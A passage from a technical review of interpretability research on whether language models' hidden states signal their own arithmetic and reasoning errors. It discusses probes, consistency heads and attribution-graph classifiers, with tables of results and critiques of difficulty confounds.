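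### Probes that read only the question

If a probe can predict success before the model has written anything, the prediction can't come from a mistake in the written work. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of the question, then averaged the states separately for questions the model later got right and wrong. The probe's direction runs from one average to the other:

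$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{right}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the midpoint between the averages. A higher score means that the model is more likely to answer correctly.

They trained the probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and also tested them on other datasets without retraining. One of these, "Math operations", contains about 6,000 short questions such as "What is 927 plus 855?" Another is GSM8K, the collection of school word problems. The text-only baseline was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces from the text. The table gives AUROC.

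| Model | Trivia: text only | Trivia: probe | Math operations: probe | GSM8K: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

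On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. The probes did better when the subject changed, except on GSM8K, where they were close to chance. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the highest AUROC only to 0.678. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal they found for factual questions doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning.

The probes' good results on Math operations may partly reflect problem difficulty, because the dataset mixes addition and subtraction with multiplication, which is much harder. Suppose a third of the questions were multiplications, and a model failed on 60% of those but on none of the others. A predictor that only checked for the word "times" would have an AUROC of 0.92, higher than any of the probes. The text-only baseline scored just 0.337 to 0.528 on this dataset, but it was trained on trivia and had little chance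 to learn how "times" relates to the model's accuracy. A fair baseline would be trained on arithmetic. For Llama 3.3 70B, asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes directly on mathematics and compared two kinds of difficulty. For about 4,000 competition problems, they had human difficulty ratings, calculated from secondary school students' results, and measured how often each model solved each problem. Probes on the hidden states before the answer predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. Hidden states therefore contain a clear measure of how hard a problem is for people, as the difficulty objection requires.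 However, the probes trained on the model's success rate predicted which problems it would fail better than the human ratings did, so they had captured more than human difficulty.

The researchers also trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed on math problems from MATH, GSM8K and AIME. Their text baseline, TF-IDF, represents a problem by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which wrote one answer per problem, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for question length. But for the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length did better than the linear probe, at 0.73 compared with 0.68.

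The linear probes predicted less well when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues took the most common of five answers to each problem and tried to predict whether it was right.

| Reasoning setting | Success rate | Linear probe AUROC | MLP probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
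| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at the high setting but that a linear boundary no longer separates it well, since the MLP did better than the linear probe there. The evidence for this is mixed, because the MLP did worse than the linear probe at the medium setting, and the rank correlation between its predictions and success rates on the competition problems fell to 0.11 at the high setting. Another plausible explanation is that the outcome depends more on what happens during a long solution, which a probe on the question cannot measure.

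This limitation matters less for bare sums. Sun and colleagues read a hidden state before the first digit of the answer, so their probes also predict an outcome the model hasn't written yet. But in a bare sum, the computation that chooses the digit happens in that state, whereas in a long solution most of the computation is still to come. Probes could therefore work well on addition but poorly on long solutions like those in GSM8K.

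### When the right verdict is already in the output scores

A probe can beat a model's written answers and still add little information beyond its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. They used each of 600 sets of premises twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with that conclusion changed to make it invalid, so the premises were equally difficult in both cases.

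Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times it was asked whether a conclusion was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. A logistic regression on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the regression's training data. Because the model always answered YES, it was wrong exactly when the conclusion was invalid, so this probe also detected the model's errors. A probe for the correct digit would likewise detect errors in a model that always writes the same digit.

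The researchers then compared the model's scores for YES and NO. YES always scored higher, but its lead was usually smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Ranking the conclusions by this lead separated valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe. The model erred mainly because it needed far too much evidence to answer NO. Accepting YES only when its lead exceeded a single threshold, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

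In larger models, the probe added even less:

| Model | AUROC from the YES and NO scores | AUROC from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The small remaining gap can still matter for errors. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe correctly classified 63.4% of those answers.

Villuri and colleagues also checked how much of the probe's performance came from the conclusion alone, since some invalid conclusions may sound implausible. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, this fell to 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises reached 0.915. A good overall score therefore reflected both the logic of the argument and an unrelated cue in the conclusion, and only the matched conclusions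 separated the two.

The probes fared worse when the models had to write their own conclusions. A predictor that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes on new logical structures. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on the hidden states. These results confirm in practice the objection that a probe may detect a hard problem rather than an error, although they come from logic problems rather than arithmetic.

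The single-number repair probably won't work for addition, because it helps when a model leans too far in one direction, and the noise formula assumes that carries are as likely to come out too high as too low. The comparison with output scores still applies to addition, so Sun and colleagues could have ranked Gemma's answers by the gap between its two highest digit scores and compared the AUROC with that of their detectors. Without that figure, we don't know how much of the detectors' accuracy requires access to hidden states.

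### Control tasks and matched pairs

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test whether a probe is too flexible. Researchers assign random labels to types of input and train the same kind of probe to predict them. For addition, they might give each combination of tens digits a random label and test the probe on new sums with the same combinations. If the probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real task may come from memorizing inputs.

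A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels before training. Kirin (2026) tried this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with probes that pick the best of several finished answers. Random choice would succeed 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, for reasons Kirin couldn't find. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's score with its own shuffled-label control as well as with chance.

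Neither control rules out the possibility that a probe detects difficulty rather than errors. Because difficulty predicts errors, a probe that detects only difficulty would fail on random labels and succeed on real ones, just as a true error detector would. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare the probes' performance with what a predictor can achieve without access to hidden states.

Matched pairs are a more direct test. Researchers pair a wrong answer with a right answer to an equally difficult problem and check how often the detector gives the wrong one the higher risk, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Kirin used the strictest kind of match, two answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It wrote several solutions to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words.

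On a first set of logic questions, a probe that read the first 48 tokens of each solution predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens. Kirin then tested whether difficulty explained this gap by adding facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, to the token-probability baseline. On 1,164 new questions, this baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states reached 0.683, so most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline included difficulty. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no gain.

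The result was clearer for 73 matched pairs of answers to the same question, where the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but the visible text could, since a TF-IDF predictor using the same 48 tokens scored 75%. The probe also did well mainly on pairs where the wrong solution stated its answer sooner, so it may have been detecting early answers rather than errors.

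On GSM8K, the two comparisons neither establish an error signal nor rule one out. Adding hidden states to a baseline of token probabilities and problem features raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.678, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.039 to 0.156. Among 253 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 61%. Only 85 of the 1,907 test answers were wrong, which left few errors to learn from.

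### Matching sums by difficulty

Kirin's same-question pairs don't work directly for a bare sum. If a model answers 327 + 471 twice and samples 7 as the first digit in one run and 8 in the other, the hidden state before that digit is identical in both runs, so a probe on that state gives both answers the same score. The pairs must therefore use different sums, or the same sum in different wordings.

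No arithmetic study appears to have paired a model's own errors with right answers of equal difficulty. The closest is *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which has 500 problems of two to four steps each, on topics such as arithmetic, percentages and rates. Each problem has a correct worked solution and at least one copy with an error, making 1,400 solutions in total. A probe therefore can't use the problem's difficulty to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But a program wrote the solutions and inserted the errors, so a probe that separates them is recognizing a mistake already in the text, not predicting one that a model is about to make.

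Wen and colleagues' data would allow a proper test of whether a probe detects errors or difficulty. Researchers could match each of the 705 sums in which Qwen3-4B wrote the fifth digit wrong with a sum it got right that had the same raw sum in that column and nearly the same carry potential. Both carry potentials should lie on the same side of the whole number, because otherwise a method that used only the operands could tell the sums apart by the direction of the likely error. If the 10,000 sums didn't provide enough close matches, researchers could easily generate more. They could then compare a pair of digit probes, a single correctness probe and the gap between the top two digit scores on the same matched sums. A method that measured only difficulty would score about 50%. A score well above that would have to come from information about the error itself or from some feature of the operands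 that the matching had missed.

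## Error signals that appear after a result is written

A detector can only forecast a mistake before the model writes the first digit of a sum, but it can look for an actual mistake once the result is in the text. It then has more information, because the model receives its own digits as input. Detecting a mistake still requires calculating the correct result, but no longer requires predicting what the model will write.

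The written digits also make carries easier to check. Suppose a model answers 147 + 255 with 302 instead of 402. To get the first digit right, it had to follow the carry from the units column through the tens column. To check that digit afterwards, the tens column is enough. Its operand digits sum to 9 and the written digit is 0, so the total must have been 10, and the hundreds column must receive a carry. For a column with raw sum $r$ and a correct written digit $s$, the input carry is $(s - r) \bmod 10$, and the carry passed left is

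$$\left\lfloor \frac{r + \big((s - r) \bmod 10\big)}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

This check involves only two columns, however long the numbers are, but it can fail if the digit to the right is wrong too. The experiments described next use much simpler sums, so they don't show whether language models make a similar check.

Finished text can also contain reasoning errors. In a calculation error, the model picks the right operation but gets the wrong number, as in 5 + 8 = 16. In a reasoning error, the model uses an operation that doesn't belong at that step, such as a multiplication it should have left until later, but may still compute the result correctly. Recomputing the equation reveals only the calculation error, so a detector for one type may not work for the other.

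### Judging a finished solution

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, tested how small models check for arithmetic errors. Each prompt contains a short word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." It ends partway through a sentence about whether the reasoning is valid, and the model's next word is its verdict. The researchers wrote eight templates and filled them with different names, objects and numbers. Both numbers being added have one digit, and their sum always has two.

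To create an error, the researchers replaced the sum with another number from 10 to 19, either in the equation or in the final answer. They paired each wrong solution with a correct one and counted a pair as a success only if the model judged both correctly. Random verdicts would succeed on 25% of the pairs, and a model that always answered "valid" would score zero. Both solutions in a pair are for the same problem, so a model can't succeed by recognizing hard problems.

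| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Three of the four models are good at spotting an error that appears once. When the solution repeats the error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four do badly, and the model that was nearly perfect on single errors does worst. Yet all four always gave the correct sum when they had to complete the equation themselves. The validation gap is this difference between how well the models compute a sum and how well they check it.

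### What consistency heads compare

To find out how the models reach their verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. The direct method would be to swap values between a correct and a wrong solution one connection at a time, as Stolfo and colleagues did with whole attention and feed-forward blocks, but a model has far too many connections for this. The researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every swap from a few runs:

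$$\text{score} = \left| (z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z} \right|.$$

Here $z$ is the connection's value, taken from both the wrong and the right solution, and $P$ is the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". The derivative measures how much $P$ changes with a small change in $z$, so the formula is accurate for larger changes only if $P$ keeps changing at the same rate.

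For each template, they ranked the connections by score, started with the top 100, and added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's score difference. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They then kept the connections that recurred across templates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left 245 connections for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the final answer, with 49 in common. The 49 shared connections alone reproduced about 79% of the score difference for equation errors and about 83% for final-answer errors, so the model seems to use largely the same parts for both.

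Most of these connections are in the middle layers, at the tokens of the final answer, and several involve attention heads. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it takes information from. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head in layer 12 links the digits of the final answer to the digits of the equation's result. The attention between two digits is high when they match and low when they differ. If the equation gives 13 and the final answer is 16, attention is high between the two 1s and low between the 3 and the 6.

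Bertolazzi and colleagues found heads that respond when digits match, which they call consistency heads, in all four models. They also found heads that respond when digits differ. A consistency head can compare two written numbers without adding 5 and 8. If both places contain 16 instead of 13, the head produces the same pattern as for a correct solution, which explains why the model doesn't detect a repeated error.

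To test this explanation, the researchers ran each model on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B, two in Qwen2.5-Math) with the patterns from a solution whose two numbers differed. All the models became much better at calling the repeated error invalid. The researchers compared this with patching randomly chosen heads and concluded that a few consistency heads can control whether a model judges a solution valid.

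The patch in this test gave the models a false signal that two identical numbers differed, but the models did not detect the wrong sum. The same patch would probably make them reject a correct solution. The experiment also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the heads acted more strongly than they normally do. The results show that these heads can determine whether a model accepts a solution, but how much they normally contribute is less certain.

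The search for circuits used only pairs that the model had judged correctly, so the circuit for spotting mismatches may leave out parts that matter when a check fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that circuits can reproduce a model's successes and still miss most of its errors. On a task where the small model GPT-2 had to choose between two names, four circuits agreed with the full model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. The models' poor scores on repeated errors don't depend on the circuit, so they remain the best evidence that checking relies on a comparison of digits.

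### Carrying the sum back to the checking layers

The models can add 5 and 8 but don't use the result when they check the equation. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that this is because the models compute the sum too late. They found that a second circuit, which computes the sum, is mostly in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are mostly in the middle layers. A linear probe trained on hidden states from solutions with repeated errors could read the correct sum reliably only in the higher layers. This matches the late appearance of the correct digit in Qwen3-4B, at layer 24 of 36.

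This matters even though the equation comes before the final answer, because attention in a given layer can only take information from the same layer at earlier tokens. A head in layer 12 at the final answer can read the equation only as the earlier layers have left it, before the model has finished adding 5 and 8. Higher layers could still make the comparison at a later token, but the models apparently haven't learned to do so reliably.

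The Phi-3 results partly support this explanation. A probe could read the correct sum fairly well from Phi-3's middle layers, and Phi-3 was also the best at detecting repeated errors. But Qwen2.5-Math detected almost none of these errors, even though probe accuracy in its middle layers was moderate, so having the correct sum available early isn't enough for a model to detect them.

A second intervention tested the explanation directly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the layer-22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer-1 residual stream at the second digit. Every sum in the experiment begins with a 1. After "5 + 8 = 1", the model's higher layers have to predict the next digit, which should be 3. If the solution has a 6 there instead, the intervention gives the early layers information about both the written digit and the predicted one.

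Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, which would bring it to roughly 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone didn't fall much. Similar transfers helped Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 considerably and Llama only modestly. This is stronger evidence than the result from patching heads, because the added information came from the model's own processing of the same solution, without anyone supplying the answer.

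The method would probably fail on mistakes the model makes itself. The researchers had inserted the 6, which differed from the model's own prediction of 3. If a model writes a 6 because 6 is its top prediction, its higher layers at that point also favour 6, and carrying their state back would confirm the error. A probe might still read the correct digit from that state, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but the early layers would have to extract it from a state that mainly leads to the wrong digit. The experiment tested only inserted errors, because the sums were so easy that the models never got them wrong.

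### Building a graph of a reasoning step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) study errors that a model has made itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and tried to tell right steps from wrong ones by how information flowed through the model. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, has four stages.

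1. They replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from the same input through a much wider middle layer. Of its 131,072 units, only 128 can be active at once. These units are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as multiplication.
2. At the last token of a step, they start from the scores of the likeliest next tokens and trace backwards which features and input tokens contributed to them. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and output scores, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.
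3. They remove weak nodes and edges, keeping those that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and describe what is left with a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features in each layer, how strongly the features are active, how densely the graph is connected, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The list also contains the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output.
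4. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

The arithmetic problems were nested expressions of single-digit numbers, using addition, subtraction and multiplication. The researchers also used logical expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and the school word problems of GSM8K. For the arithmetic and logic steps, they kept a label only if a larger language model and a program both assigned it. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be calculated correctly from an earlier wrong result. That left 155,434 arithmetic steps, of which 1.2% were wrong.

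The graph classifier had the highest AUROC on all three tasks. The table compares it with a selection of simpler methods.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 0.925 | 0.702 | 0.759 |
| Energy (one number computed from all output scores) | 0.765 | 0.626 | 0.511 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.619 | 0.549 | 0.588 |
| Logistic probe on hidden states | 0.542 | 0.559 | 0.529 |
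| MLP probe on hidden states | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.536 |

The probes are surprisingly weak, given that Sun and colleagues' detectors were more than 90% accurate on bare sums. One reason may be that Zhao's probes use the average hidden state of a whole step, while Sun and colleagues' detectors read the state just before the result, from which the model generates the number. A version of Zhao's probes that used only the last token did slightly worse. The two studies may also involve different kinds of errors. The table therefore shows that the graph contains a signal these two probes missed, but a better-placed probe might have found more of it.

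Even an AUROC of 0.925 leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. If the classifier were set to catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would also flag 37% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, it would find 114 of the errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

The shape of the graph contributed least to the result, although Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to structural fingerprints of wrong reasoning. Removing the measures of connections and paths lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell to 0.883 without the statistics on the activity and influence of individual features.

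### Before and after the step

The same study is one of the few that directly compare predicting an error with detecting one. The researchers built a second set of graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question.

| Position of the graph | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.860 | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| After the step | 0.925 | 0.702 | 0.759 |

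Including the written step raises the AUROC by about 0.07 on arithmetic and logic but does not raise it on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore available before the step is written. Some of it could reflect how hard the next step is, since a long expression with many brackets gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later graph does better because it contains the full trace of the faulty computation, but I think another explanation fits the method better. The hidden state at the last token of a step produces the next token, often a line break, and the graph represents the computation behind that prediction. The model chose the wrong number or operation several tokens earlier. The graph may therefore capture how the model detects a mistake already in its input, rather than how it made the mistake.

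The signal hardly transfers between tasks. The rows below show the classifier's training task, and the columns show its test task.

| Trained on | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.458 |
| Logic | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.759 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.706 | 0.652 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic does little better than chance on GSM8K, even though GSM8K solutions contain a lot of arithmetic. Sun and colleagues' addition probes kept about 85% accuracy on GSM8K steps, but those steps contained only additions in the same equation format. Errors in ordinary GSM8K solutions also include misreading the problem and choosing the wrong operation. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on all three tasks does nearly as well as one trained only on the task being tested, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error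 if its training data includes examples of each.

### Switching off a multiplication feature

In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 98 + 7 = 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the graph showed that a last-layer feature the researchers associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they reran the model up to that point and held this feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

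Correcting the error in a second example required the opposite change. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and correctly answered −41.

Both errors were in the reasoning, since the model correctly calculated the operations it had chosen (7 × 14 is 98, and −1 − 41 is −42). Neither example therefore shows that changing a feature can repair a slip such as a wrong carry. Zhao and colleagues take the corrections as evidence that the patterns in the graph help cause the errors, but this evidence is weak because they report only two examples and no success rate. In the first example, the feature was also in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the output. Suppressing a feature that favours "multiply" there is likely to make the model choose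 another operation, whatever caused the original mistake.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens using 32 high-end processors, and checking each step requires a separate graph. They describe the method as a scientific instrument and don't propose it for everyday use.

### A direction linked to "Wait"

Reasoning models are trained to write long solutions in which they try out ideas, backtrack and check their work. They often begin a correction with "Wait" or "But", which gives researchers a visible sign that the model has reacted to a mistake. An informal weekend experiment with preliminary results used these words to look for an error signal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

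The experiment used solutions to MATH problems, cut off about halfway, and a second copy of each with the last number changed. It kept only the 44% of pairs in which the change made words like "Wait" clearly more likely. The average hidden state of the changed copies at layer 20, minus that of the unchanged copies, gave a direction. Moving a hidden state along this direction alone accounted for most of the difference in how likely the model was to start correcting itself.

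Steering the value along the direction high made the model begin to correct text that contained no mistake, and steering it low made the model continue past real mistakes, including a false statement about the capital of France. The value rose as soon as the model read the altered number, well before where a correction would normally start.

In a check of unaltered solutions, the highest value fell on a clear error that the model had made itself and never corrected. This suggests that the direction tracks something about errors beyond the decision to write "Wait". But it is one example from a small search, and nobody counted how often the direction misses errors or responds to correct text. The selection of pairs also favoured mistakes that the model reacts to. Changing a number in a solution usually creates what looks like a calculation slip or a copying mistake, so the method provides little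 evidence about a badly chosen approach.

### Probes on intermediate answers

A reasoning model may reach an answer, recheck it and try again several times before it stops. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split long solutions at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part, after the model had written the answer. They tested six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

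For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Larger models generally did better, and one with 32 billion parameters exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though its AIME test set contained only 104 intermediate answers. The scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when a probe gave answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them were.

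Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH also worked well on the other dataset. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, slightly above the one trained on GSM8K. On AIME, the MATH probe scored 0.76, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.28 instead of 0.03.

The researchers then tested how early the signal appears by reading hidden states partway through each attempt. Probe accuracy was 79% at the end, 74% shortly before the end, 69% halfway and 65% a tenth of the way through. Here too, some of the signal appears before the result and some appears with it. About 77% of the model's answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the best probe. AUROC is a fairer measure, but it compares answers from different problems, so it can partly reflect how hard the problems are.

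In practice, the probe can be used to stop the model early. The Llama model solved 88.6% of the MATH problems when it ran to the end. When it stopped at the first answer that the probe gave at least an 85% chance of being correct, it solved 88.2% and wrote about 24% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 90%, it kept its full accuracy and saved 19%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length. The saving comes from skipping further checks on answers that are already right, so the result doesn't show that a probe can help correct a wrong one. The 2026 study *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* notes that this work did not test whether steering along the probe's direction makes a model's reasoning more correct.

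*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a larger difference between early and late readings. Its linear probe predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step and 0.95 from the whole solution, while a classifier that used surface features of the text scored 0.59. The models' own confidence ratings were of little help, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

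None of these scores separates arithmetic slips from wrong reasoning. A wrong answer to a MATH problem may come from a bad multiplication, a misremembered formula or a missed case, and all three get the same label. A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.84 by detecting flawed approaches and still miss most carry errors.

### Four tokens into the solution

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, read hidden states even earlier, after a fixed number of solution tokens. The main results come from 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline combining next-token entropy with text length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that a model's assessment of its own success emerges within the first few tokens.

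Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe's output is a forecast, and problem difficulty explains much of its accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting from the group alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. It therefore detects more than which group a problem belongs to, but the extra signal may still reflect difficulty, which also varies within each group.

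Another problem is that David stopped every solution after 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 solutions were unfinished at that point. Only about 620 answers counted as wrong, so a large share of the "errors" may be solutions that ran out of space. If so, the probe partly predicts how long a solution will be. David suggests using such a probe to decide when to run a problem again or pass it to a person, and predicting unfinished solutions could still be useful for that. But such a prediction is much weaker evidence that a model notices its own mistakes than a reading taken after the answer.

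## Using the signal to correct the answer

A detector that only classifies answers as right or wrong can trigger a second attempt, but it can't supply the correct digit. Researchers have used probes that predict the correct digit both to steer the model and to overwrite its choice. Wen and colleagues also propose a consistency check, which overwrites a digit only if it doesn't fit the column's raw sum and carry.

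### Asking the model to redo the step

Sun and colleagues tested re-prompting on their 685 steps from addition-only word problems. They used the single MLP detector at layer 25, trained only on bare sums. When it flagged a step, they added a short message saying the step looked wrong, followed by the equation up to the equals sign. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the result again. A step counted as correct only if the whole number was right.

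The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The researchers tried five messages:

| What the message says | Flagged errors corrected | Falsely flagged steps preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 of 178 (11.8%) | 22 of 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 of 178 (11.8%) | 22 of 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 of 178 (10.1%) | 22 of 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 of 178 (9.0%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
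| "I made an error", and a promise to work step by step | 11 of 178 (6.2%) | 22 of 22 |

Even the best messages left 157 of the flagged errors uncorrected. The last message did worst, but it wasn't a fair test of working step by step. The equation up to the equals sign came directly after it, so the model had to give the result before writing any steps.

About half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the detector found roughly half of the errors, and re-prompting corrected about 6% of all errors. The benefit is less certain at natural error rates. When Gemma used the required format, 94.1% of its steps were right, so 1,000 steps would contain 59 errors. The detector would flag about 31 of these errors, along with about 60 right steps. Re-prompting would correct about four of the errors, but if it also spoiled 6% of the flagged right steps, the gain would disappear. The 22 right steps were all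 preserved, but that doesn't rule this out, because a method that spoils 6% of right steps would still preserve all 22 about a quarter of the time.

### Steering and replacement

Wen and colleagues compared all four methods on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They trained their probes on 8,000 sums, used 1,000 for validation and kept 1,000 for testing. The methods work digit by digit, and the model generates each new digit from text that includes the earlier corrections.

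Replacement is the simplest correction method. An MLP is trained to predict the correct digit from the last layer's hidden state, and its prediction always replaces the model's digit. This needs no separate error detector, because the answer doesn't change when the two digits agree.

Steering leaves the final choice to the model. A linear probe with one weight vector per digit predicts a digit $c$, and the researchers add a multiple of that digit's weight vector to the hidden state:

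$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{w}_c.$$

As in the experiment that pushed states from 4 to 5, a push at the last layer mainly shifts the digit scores. Steering there is therefore similar to replacement, but it changes the model's original digit only when that digit's score exceeds the score of $c$ by a small enough margin. Wen and colleagues used the validation sums to choose $\lambda$ from five values between 0 and 1.

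Steering can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports this trade-off on reasoning problems and adds a classifier that predicts from the prompt whether the model will fail. The method steers only when the classifier predicts failure. On AIME problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83. The classifier's mistakes limit how much this kind of steering can help.

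### The consistency check

The consistency check uses two MLP probes on the last layer. One reads the last digit of the column's raw sum, $\hat{r}$, and the other estimates the carry potential, $\hat{\Phi}$. For each digit the model is about to write, the algorithm does the following:

1. It reads $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{\Phi}$ from the hidden state.
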